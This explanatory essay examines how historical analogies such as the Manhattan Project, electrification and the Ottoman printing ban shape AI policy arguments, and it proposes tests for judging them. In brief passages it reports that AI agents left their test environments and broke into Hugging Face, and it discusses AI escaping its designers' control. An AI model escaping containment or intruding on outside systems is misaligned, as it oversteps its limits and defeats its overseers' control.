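The Obama administration's 2009 debate about Afghanistan, in which both sides argued from Vietnam, is the closest precedent outside technology for the quarrel over the Manhattan Project. *“Afghanistanization;” the Obama Administration’s Use of the Vietnam Analogy*, a Dartmouth student paper by Hornstein, uses Khong's terms for the two lessons Americans took from that war. "Vietnam syndrome" is the belief that the United States should keep out of messy foreign wars where it has no vital interest. "Massive force syndrome" is the belief that it lost in Vietnam because it didn't fight hard enough.

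Obama and his aides circulated *Lessons in Disaster*, Gordon Goldstein's book about how Johnson's White House went to war in Vietnam. Supporters of a bigger effort in Afghanistan preferred Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which argues that American forces were succeeding in the years after 1968 and that Washington then threw it away. Goldstein's readers would want to avoid being drawn in, and Sorley's would call for more patience. They were divided over whether the United States could have won in Vietnam.

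Vice-President Joe Biden warned that the country might get "locked into Vietnam". Richard Holbrooke, the special envoy, whose first diplomatic posting was to Vietnam in 1962, told Obama that guerrillas win in a stalemate, but he still backed the immediate deployment of 17,000 more troops. Hornstein reads Biden's warnings as support for a quick build-up too, but Biden was presumably against sending more troops, since he said they could lock the president into Vietnam.

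Hornstein concludes that both lessons shaped the policy. The lesson of massive force explains why Obama sent more troops, and Vietnam syndrome explains why he planned to bring them home. But an analogy with two opposite lessons can explain almost any policy afterwards. Khong's argument about 1965 was more demanding, because he asked which option each analogy favoured.

Obama avoided the comparison with Vietnam in public, while his advisers kept making it in private. This is some evidence that the analogy influenced their thinking, because an analogy meant mainly to sell the policy to voters would probably have been used in public. Holbrooke also had his own memories of Vietnam, formed more than forty years before anyone asked him about Afghanistan.

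On the other side, people's politics predicted fairly well which war they compared Iraq to. Hornstein cites a study by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Amy Corning, in which 84% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans chose Vietnam over the Second World War as the better comparison for the Iraq War. Both groups had lived through the same Vietnam War. They may have drawn different lessons from it long before Iraq, but it seems at least as likely that many of them chose the comparison that fit what they already thought of the war in Iraq.

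### Influence in both directions

Analogies and conclusions may influence each other, which neither position allows for. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complicated legal case with arguments on both sides, including rival analogies. The students rated each argument by itself before seeing the case and again after reaching a verdict.

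In one comparison, the researchers changed a single piece of information. According to Simon et al. (2004), more students then decided for the side the new information favoured, and their opinions on the other points in the case also shifted to fit, even though those points had little or nothing to do with the change. The students said they were highly confident, although the case was difficult and ambiguous.

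The theory behind this is that people judge a set of beliefs together. Each belief supports some of the others and conflicts with the rest, and the mind keeps adjusting them until they fit. An argument can push someone towards a verdict, which then makes the argument look stronger.

Suppose an official became more worried about China in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its model. On this theory, she might also start to find the Manhattan Project a better comparison for AI, and perhaps think less of Bohr's proposal to Roosevelt, although DeepSeek's model is no evidence about either. If someone asked her later, she could sincerely say that the history had persuaded her. So people's accounts of how they came to a view, including the ones Khong collected, can't settle whether they reasoned from an analogy or chose it afterwards.

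### What would tell them apart in the AI debate

Reading what the camps publish won't settle the question either. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute that concentrates on the harms AI does now. They compared them partly on whether each presents AI as the next step in a long history of technology or as a break with it. They argue that such stories narrow the policies that governments consider. That may be true, but the people who wrote these manifestos had already made up their minds. Andreessen dismisses his critics as "Luddites", for example, but that is no evidence that the history of the Luddites made him an optimist.

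An experiment could separate the two positions more clearly. Researchers would give everyone the same description of AI, randomly assign each person a comparison with the atomic bomb, electricity or the printing press, and then ask about licensing. If the answers differed between the groups, the comparison would have influenced them. It would help to ask the same people again some weeks later, in case the effect had worn off. It would also help to test people with firm opinions about AI separately, because a comparison might easily sway someone who has never thought about licensing but have no effect on an employee of OpenAI.

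Correcting the history is a more direct test. People who reasoned from a false or doubtful claim about the past should become less confident in their view of AI when they learn of the problem, while people who chose the claim afterwards should mostly replace it with another. A softened view is strong evidence that someone relied on the claim, but an unchanged view is only weak evidence that they didn't, because even people who reason from an example usually have other reasons too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correction would soften the views of 40% of people who had relied on an example and 5% of people who had added it afterwards. If we started out 50% confident that someone had relied on the example, a softened view would raise that to 89% (a likelihood ratio of 8), while an unchanged view would lower it only to 39% (a ratio of 0.6/0.95, or 0.63).

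To be a useful test, the correction also has to threaten the conclusion. LeCun kept his view of AI regulation when a minister told him that the sultans had been protecting calligraphers as well as religion. That shows very little, because the new story supported his argument at least as well as the old one. His response to Schwartz's doubts about the ban itself would be more informative.

Altman cited a nuclear precedent in 2023 but later moved from supporting licensing to favouring a hands-off approach. Nobody had discovered anything new about nuclear inspections in the meantime, so a correction to the history can't explain the change. He may have decided that AI was less like nuclear technology than he had thought, or that licences would slow his company down.

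## Whether past technologies can be used to forecast AI

Someone can reason sincerely from the Manhattan Project or the printing press and still be wrong to expect AI to turn out the same way. People disagree about how to use past technologies to think about AI. Some forecast AI from how similar technologies usually turned out. Others think AI has no close precedent, so predicting it requires studying AI itself. A third group uses history for concepts, warnings and policy ideas, and mostly avoids predictions.

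### Starting with the usual outcome

Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments with thousands of volunteers. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes an invented American family, the Renzettis, and asks how likely they are to own a pet. Most people look for clues in the description, such as the small house or the young son. The best forecasters would first find out what share of American households have a pet, which was 62%, and then adjust for what they know about the Renzettis.

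In this example, the *reference class* (the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns a new one) is American households, and the *base rate* (the frequency of the outcome in that set) is 62%. Starting from the base rate makes sense because people tend to give vivid details too much weight. But a forecaster of AI has far fewer past cases to count than the millions of American households, and has to look further ahead than the tournaments, which mostly asked about events in the next year or so.

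Narayanan and Kapoor reason about AI in a similar way, though they don't calculate a percentage. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the reference class is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and the internet, which have uses across most of the economy. They forecast how fast AI will change the economy by dividing the process into four stages: researchers invent new methods, such as large language models; developers turn those methods into products; people and firms start using the products; and organisations, and sometimes laws and social norms, change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in AI methods needn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

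"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by installing electric power in existing factories. The gains came when they rebuilt the factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Owners in many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

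This is a better argument than a count of slow technologies, because it includes a reason for the slowness that might also apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI can't learn it by reading, and in dangerous work AI can't safely learn by making mistakes. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but because mistakes on the road can kill people, this took more than two decades.

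Hospitals and courts have been slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One of the more complex tools, sold by the medical software company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

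Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. They also expect people to move to new work as machines take over their old work, and Altman told the Senate the same thing in 2023. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two were puzzled that readers had started to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They wrote that a bad model was not evidence for their theory and that a breakthrough would not be evidence against it.

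No new model can count as evidence against the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology*, but the thesis can be tested in other ways. The paper predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

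Critics doubt that slowness is the right thing to compare. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be gradual and still be different in kind from earlier ones. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, only better. If it does, people will have no other work to move to. The blogger suggests that developers could acquire the unwritten knowledge in organisations by paying people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings. That might work for tasks a camera can capture, but it would be less useful for working out how a new factory should look, which was the slow part of electrification.

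### One technology, several base rates

Anyone who uses a base rate must first decide which class of cases the new case belongs to. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It arises even with the Renzettis, because families with young children may own more pets than households in general. The choice matters far more for AI. In the description of *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show with Narayanan, the question was whether AI was a new species, for which historical analogies don't hold, or something "more normal than that".

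Laplace's rule of succession shows how much a forecast about AI depends on whether past technologies are a valid guide. If an outcome occurred in k of n past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a short record from giving a probability of 0 or 1. The table applies the rule to whether AI will destroy or replace humanity. The first count is invented, and the last is Scott Alexander's rough count from his reply to Tyler Cowen.

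| What AI is a case of | Past cases | Cases that ended in disaster | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of worldwide doom | 50 predictions | 0 | 1/52, or 2% |
| A general-purpose technology | Electricity, computers, the internet | 0 | 1/5, or 20% |
| The arrival of a more capable competitor | 12 successor species | 12 | 13/14, or 93% |

The 20% in the middle row doesn't mean that electricity was dangerous. Three cases are simply too few to move the formula far from the 50% it gives when there is no record at all. So the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor chose is informative about speed but says almost nothing about extinction. If a forecaster widens it to all of the roughly 100 major inventions that Alexander mentioned, the figure drops to 1%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. (It is also a record that only survivors could compile.)

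The class of failed predictions has a different problem, because it mixes religious prophecies with warnings that people acted on. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Kennedy's warning would count as a failed prediction, but governments spent years negotiating to prevent what he feared.

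A fairer class might be scientists who warned about their own field. Physicists correctly warned of a nuclear arms race, but the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in 1974 seem to have been mostly wrong. With one disaster in two cases, the rule gives 50%, but two cases are too few for a reliable forecast.

The competitor class looks alarming because every case in it ended badly for the existing species. But none of those species designed its successor, tested it and decided which version to keep. People who think this difference is critical will reject the whole class as a guide to AI, unlike those who think a more capable AI could escape its designers' control.

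A forecaster who is unsure which class AI belongs to can combine them. Someone who is 90% confident that AI belongs with the 100 inventions, and gives the remaining 10% to the competitors, gets a risk of about 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%). At 99% confidence, the risk falls to about 2%. The counts are the same in both cases, and the risk changes with the forecaster's judgement about what kind of thing AI is. No base rate provides that judgement, so it has to come from thinking about AI directly.

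### Studying the thing itself

In his 2008 essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, advised people to ask how a thing works inside and not what else it resembles. He accepts base rates when the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. For example, students who want to know when they will finish a thesis should ask how long other students took. He doesn't think AI is similar enough to past technologies to be forecast this way.

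His targets in those years included the researcher who built a neural network, noted that the brain is also a network, and expected intelligence to emerge. The example is less convincing now, since today's AI systems are neural networks. He could fairly reply that neural networks had resembled the brain for decades without producing much. Developers got results after they had far more data and computing power, and they couldn't tell from the comparison with the brain how much would be enough.

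Safety advocates also use many surface analogies. Russell has said that building AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. The researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear its owner's face off as an adult. Yudkowsky has described a chatbot as an unseen actress who is playing a character for now.

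People who want to drop such analogies ask why Cotra chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a friendly AI might turn out to be dangerous, but to show that this is likely, she would need a reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever. They worry that listeners come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, although nobody has argued for the details. They would rather discuss how developers train and test their models, and what customers will pay for.

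Accelerationists' analogies deserve the same treatment. In that conversation Cotra also considered the comparison with Google Maps, which has never run out of control. She rejected it because programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, but nobody writes out a large AI model's behaviour that way. Critics can check this causal claim, and its strength doesn't depend on the comparison.

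The case for studying AI directly has become stronger as AI has improved. In 2015, nobody could observe how an AI agent would behave when it had a goal and a way out of its test environment. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had left their test environments. An observation like that should count for more than any comparison with aliens or chimpanzees.

But people who reject analogies still have to make claims about systems that don't exist yet. They often extrapolate from current trends, which means using recent AI models as the reference class and assuming the next ones will resemble them. They also have little theory to draw on, because researchers only partly understand what happens inside a trained network. Testing a model in a laboratory can't show how long hospitals will take to reorganise around it. The history of electrification is probably still a more useful guide to that than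 anything a developer can measure.

### How accurate are forecasts from analogies?

Psychologists and management researchers have measured how well people forecast from analogies, though not for technologies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts simply gave a forecast. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then worked out a forecast from the second group's answers.

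INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study by the same researchers. The conflicts in that study included a quarrel between football players and management and a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. It supplies the figures for guessing and for students.

| Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
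| Students, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Listing analogies systematically helped a good deal, but expertise alone hardly helped, and working with others didn't help. The experts in the last row may have done well because they already knew more, so the 60% can't be attributed to the procedure alone.

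These results offer some support for forecasting from history, but only when people do it carefully. Chris Wright did nothing like this when he compared AI with the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. The procedure would have required him to list other cases, perhaps the electrical grid and the space race, and rate them all before drawing a conclusion.

The results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to predict AI, because more than half of the experts' forecasts were wrong even with the procedure. In related experiments, forecasts based on role-play, in which people acted out the parties to the conflict, were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies. Simulating the particular situation worked better than looking for similar ones, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's side.

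Direct experience of past technologies is also rare. A forecaster may have worked on internet policy or for a biotechnology company, but nobody alive managed a factory when electric motors were new. Unlike a border dispute, which has few possible outcomes and ends fairly soon, AI has no agreed list of outcomes, and people could wait decades to learn whose forecast was right.

### Concepts, warnings and options

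People who don't trust historical comparisons as forecasts may still find them useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often reject such comparisons because AI is software, has many uses and comes from private companies. Hatz replies that many of the works didn't depend on the two technologies being closely similar, because they weren't trying to copy a nuclear policy.

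Some AI forecasts borrow concepts developed for earlier technologies. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from trying to dominate through superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Another group combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending more on safety sometimes increases the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

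Other works use past technologies as warnings. One argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that an AI agreement locking in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Differences between the technologies can also be warnings. Inspectors can look for uranium with a radiation detector, but chips aren't radioactive, so AI inspections can't rely on that part of the nuclear system.

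History can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious politicians considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. This never happened, but the fact that they considered it makes a similar proposal for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

The political scientist Matthijs Maas has catalogued analogies for AI, and Hatz cites his catalogue for comparisons with fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. With so many available, relying on one looks arbitrary. In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians of science and technology Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that policymakers usually consider only the Manhattan Project or the Asilomar conference on gene splicing. They add the forensic technologies that American police and courts have adopted over the past century. The bomb raised questions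 of national security and gene splicing raised questions of local safety, while forensic technologies affect the civil rights of individuals. A government that compares AI only to the bomb could easily overlook people whom a faulty system wrongly identifies as suspects.

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering without deciding which of them it resembles. He thinks an international system like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses little risk could be governed lightly, as the internet is. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, he suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a model and urges caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

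This is a sensible way to use history when nobody knows what AI will become. But it doesn't settle the main dispute, because accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about which of those descriptions fits AI. LeCun would say open models are like the internet, while Amodei would say the most capable models are much more like the atomic bomb.

Using history for warnings also involves more prediction than it seems to. Anyone who says that an unfair treaty failed in 1946 and would fail again is making a forecast, and needs the same kind of causal link that Narayanan and Kapoor need. Borrowed concepts can contain hidden forecasts too. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, assumes that each country could find the other's data centres and damage them in time. Only the last use is free of prediction, because it claims just that a policy is worth discussing.

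Hatz also raises the practical difficulty that by the time researchers finish studying one historical episode, AI may have changed enough to make a different one more relevant. Early studies of the nuclear analogy concentrated on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to foresee a weapon that didn't yet exist. Later studies moved on to treaties and regulators.

### Is AI spreading slowly?

The forecast of slow diffusion is one that people can begin to check, and its supporters and critics don't even agree about the present.

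More than a billion people now use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that almost 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, 62% of people said they were using it by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* had already concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months.

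Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people take much longer to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They also consider the usual comparisons between ChatGPT and other products unfair, because Instagram was useful only once a person's friends had joined, and Spotify was at first open only by invitation.

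The comparison with the personal computer has a similar flaw, since a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free. It also ignores how much people use each one. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures show why counting users can mislead, but they are poor evidence about 2026 because use has grown since then.

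Businesses have moved more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected this to reach 22% within six months. Most adopters used it in three functions or fewer, such as marketing or IT. Adoption was much higher among large firms, and half or more of the very large ones in finance, information and professional services used AI. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

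Software is a tougher test of the theory because AI is very good at writing code and programmers adopted it quickly. If bottlenecks appear there, they are likely to appear in hospitals and factories too. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, but that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest. They also pointed out that social media recommendation systems run on increasingly general models, yet programmers still have to write the surrounding code by hand, sometimes about a million lines of it.

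This fits slow diffusion, but it is the judgement of the people who proposed the theory and is more than a year and a half old. Stanford HAI reports measurable productivity gains from AI within narrow tasks. That is consistent with their view, but it doesn't show how much more finished software people are getting.

AI research fits the normal-technology view less easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, the kind used in most tests of its research ability. But they see a widening gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. They had leading AI agents produce research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

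| Evidence | Which view it supports |
|---|---|
| More than a billion users | Neither very strongly, since a free product on an existing network would spread quickly on both views |
| 18% of firms using AI, mostly in a few functions | Slow diffusion |
| AI excelling at self-contained coding problems, with a modest effect on software engineering as of 2025 | Slow diffusion |
| Rapid progress at research tasks that are easy to verify | The critics, at least for AI research |
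| Expert reviewers rejecting AI agents' research papers | The normal-technology view, for now |

Progress in AI research matters so much because an AI company is the first user of the tools it invents, so it can skip most of the delays that slowed electrification. Its staff already understand the product, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval to let an agent run an experiment. If agents speed up the research that produces better agents, the result is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the work of improving AI. The history of electricity can't show how this process would go, because electric motors didn't design better motors.

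Scott Alexander regards recursive self-improvement as a main point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They replied in 2025 that they didn't see it as one, because better software can't remove obstacles outside the software. A system that designed a thousand new drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials. This argument is strong for drugs but weaker for anything an AI system can do entirely through computers. *Lab vs. Life* puts the underlying question well in its subtitle, which asks whether artificial general intelligence can be developed "in an ivory tower".

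Slow diffusion also can't protect against dangers that arise before a product is on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any bank or hospital having to adopt them first. For this kind of risk, the laboratory escape that biologists feared in 1974 is a closer comparison than the electrical grid.

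In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to a conference of AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of that sort. He was not very worried about this, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

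Kapoor and colleagues have also started to test how close AI is to automating AI research. They announced a research organisation that will study this, among other things, and plan to repeat their experiment with research papers regularly as newer models come out.

Proofs of famous theorems can't replace this test, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether open-ended research was worth doing. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the history of electricity will become a much less reliable guide to how quickly AI improves, though perhaps not to how quickly hospitals change.

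## Tests for telling an informative analogy from a rhetorical one

People who know the weaknesses of historical comparisons keep making them. According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on using history in government, believed that "policymakers are going to analogise from history regardless", so the sensible aim is to help them do it better. Philosophers of science have worked on the same problem, mostly with examples from physics, and several of their proposals also work on arguments about AI.

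### The link and what would break it

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found a ginger beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The judges reasoned that the maker could foresee such harm and that the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, another court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But the principle did not protect a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects.

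The courts looked at why the first manufacturer had been liable and ignored the fact that a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is.

Paul Bartha's two conditions for a good analogy describe this way of reasoning. The first, *prior association*, requires whoever draws the analogy to state a clear connection, within the source case, between the features it shares with the target and the outcome. The second, *potential for generalisation*, is met when nothing known about the target blocks the same connection there. The ginger beer maker owed a duty of care partly because customers couldn't inspect the drink, so the workman's chance to inspect the crane was a critical difference.

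One such difference can outweigh any number of similarities. In *Analogy in the natural sciences*, Bartha (2015) repeats Mary Hesse's example of whether there might be people on the Moon. The Moon is round, like the Earth, but its lack of an atmosphere matters much more because people need air to live.

Extra similarities can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, while ancient Mars was probably warmer. Ancient Mars is more likely to have had life even though it resembles Antarctica less, because cold makes life harder. Likewise, the fact that AI companies may leak secrets, as Los Alamos did, is a similarity that weakens the argument for an AI race.

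An analogy that meets both conditions may still show only that an idea deserves investigation, not that it is probably true.

### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks nobody will ever find general conditions that separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he lists several analogies that seemed sound but failed. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones like a fluid, so scientists concluded that it was a substance whose total amount never changed. By the mid-19th century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so physicists supposed that light waves must also have a medium, the ether. In both cases the causal link was clear and nobody yet knew of a critical difference. Norton points out that textbook warnings about "false analogy" use examples where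 we already know the answer.

In his view, an analogy is only as good as some particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. The same thing happens to mountain tops on Earth at dawn, so he concluded that the Moon had mountains. But the comparison with Earth wasn't essential, since the tip of a person's nose also lights up before the rest of it when they turn towards a lamp in a dark room. Galileo's conclusion depended on the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the Moon.

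Engineers treat analogies in much the same way. According to the Reynolds analogy, a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process by which friction slows it down. As an equation, this is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St (the Stanton number) measures the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation to find out how good the analogy was, and found that it was roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but failed for liquids.

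If Norton is right, people who argue over the Manhattan Project analogy should put most of their effort into finding out how quickly rivals can copy AI models. Once they knew that, they would hardly need the analogy.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that there is no universal logic of analogy, but thinks Norton often has the order wrong, because people often find the fact that covers both cases only after an analogy makes them look for it. For example, the three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at one point, so a mathematician can reasonably guess that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too, before knowing any theorem that covers both shapes. Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting such a guess to a polite, moderately sceptical critic, who looks for obstacles. How much the advocate has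 to establish depends on the setting.

Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, disagree with both. They object that Bartha's key terms, such as "critical" and "relevant", are ambiguous. They would have people state the background assumption that connects the shared features to the outcome, because that assumption limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. For Asilomar, the assumption might be that leading researchers who fear the same danger can keep a voluntary pause. Stating it shows that the argument relies on a claim about many fields but has evidence from only one.

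Norton seems to be right about what settles an argument, and Bartha about how people reach that point. Nobody yet has the general facts about advanced AI that Norton would want, so for now a list of questions is useful, as long as people don't treat it as a proof.

### Questions for officials

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May advised officials to begin by listing what they knew, what was unclear and what they presumed.

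Their example, as a review in The New York Review of Books retells it, is a crisis from 1979. American officials learned of Soviet troops in Cuba and presumed they had just arrived. The public was alarmed for weeks before anyone established that the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. By then, President Carter's arms treaty with the Soviet Union had been delayed for months and had lost many of its supporters in the Senate.

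Officials were then supposed to list the likenesses and differences between the past event and the present one. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), May thought that anyone who couldn't find at least three of each should discuss the matter further. Donato cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of people handling analogies well. Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful. The comparison that persuaded Kennedy not to order a surprise air strike on Cuba was a moral one, with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

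Neustadt and May also recommended "Alexander's question", which asks, in effect, what evidence would make decision-makers change course, and to what. It comes from the swine flu scare of 1976, when David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating the whole country. He had the 1918 flu in mind. His memo described a new pandemic as a strong possibility, and officials called its probability "unknown". Russell Alexander, one of the expert advisers, raised the question, but the advisory committee never answered it.

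President Ford announced the programme without conditions, so he had no set grounds for changing his mind when the epidemic did not come, and the government did not suspend the vaccinations until December. *Reflections*, a chapter of the study of the affair that Neustadt wrote with Harvey Fineberg, suggests that the government could have made the vaccine at once but started giving it only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Leading sceptics said that if the disease had reappeared, they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months.

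### Which property of the technology?

A comparison between two technologies can also fail because nobody has said which property they share. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, ask whether someone who compares AI to the printing press means how widely it spreads information, how it disrupts established authorities or how fast it changes culture. Each would imply a different policy.

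One proposal is to describe every technology by its site (the human activity it affects), its governing logic (how it organises that activity) and its mechanism (how it physically does so). The site matters because the same mechanism can have different effects in different activities. The telegraph made news travel faster, but in commodity markets it made modern speculation possible. A library catalogue and a chatbot share a site, since people use both to find things out. Their logic differs because a catalogue points the reader to a source, while a chatbot composes an answer.

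Qadri and her co-authors then separate *structural* consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from *contingent* ones, which depend on choices still open to people and institutions. The printing press's ability to produce thousands of identical texts was structural, while the break-up of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also required movements to translate the Bible and local princes who protected the reformers.

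They admit that people can dispute where the line falls. For example, people may disagree about whether it is impossible to trace how a large AI model reached an answer or whether developers have spent too little on finding out. An accelerationist and a safety advocate could easily put the same harm on opposite sides of the line, but they would at least be arguing about AI.

### The six tests

Together these proposals give six questions for anyone who argues from history about AI:

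1. Is the history true? This covers the claimed causes as well as the events, and it is where Neustadt and May's list of the known, the unclear and the presumed is most useful.
2. Does the argument name the causal link? If it doesn't, nobody can check the rest.
3. Does the link hold for AI? Here the critic looks for a critical difference, and asks whether the outcome came from the technology's mechanism or from conditions that people could change.
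4. Would the person have dropped the analogy if the event had ended differently? If not, the event isn't supporting the conclusion.
5. Has the person counted comparable cases that point the other way? Walliser and his colleagues illustrate such a counter-analogy with Bruges, which people call the Venice of the north because of its canals. Someone more interested in trade could reply that the real Venice of the north is Antwerp.
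6. Does the analogy yield a dated prediction that the rival reading doesn't? This turns Alexander's question into something both sides can check.

### The Ottoman ban as a warning against restriction

LeCun's argument is usually that the Ottoman sultans banned the printing press and their people missed out on the learning it brought to Europe. He concludes that governments that restrict AI now would harm their own people in a similar way.

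The history fails. Sorting the claims as Neustadt and May suggest shows how much of the story people have presumed.

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Known | A sultan permitted printing in Istanbul in 1727, and few books followed for a long time |
| Known | The empire took almost three centuries to sanction printing in its own language |
| Unclear | Whether there was an earlier ban whose text is lost |
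| Presumed | Calligraphers were behind the sultans' refusal |
| Presumed | Printing would have flourished if the sultans had allowed it |

LeCun names the causal link, saying that cheap books led to wider reading, which led to science and better government. The weak part of his argument is the role of the printing ban, because so little changed once printing was legal.

Part of the link holds for AI. The press made it cheap to produce identical copies, and anyone who downloads an open model can copy it for almost nothing. Qadri and colleagues would call that a structural similarity, so LeCun's comparison is better than a remark that both inventions were important. But because models are so easy to copy, a developer can't recall a dangerous one after releasing it, which is what safety advocates fear. The restrictions also differ. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 were for powerful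 models, so people could have kept using weaker ones, whereas a total ban on printing would have left readers with only manuscripts. LeCun's comparison therefore fits a ban on all open models much better than a licence for the most powerful ones.

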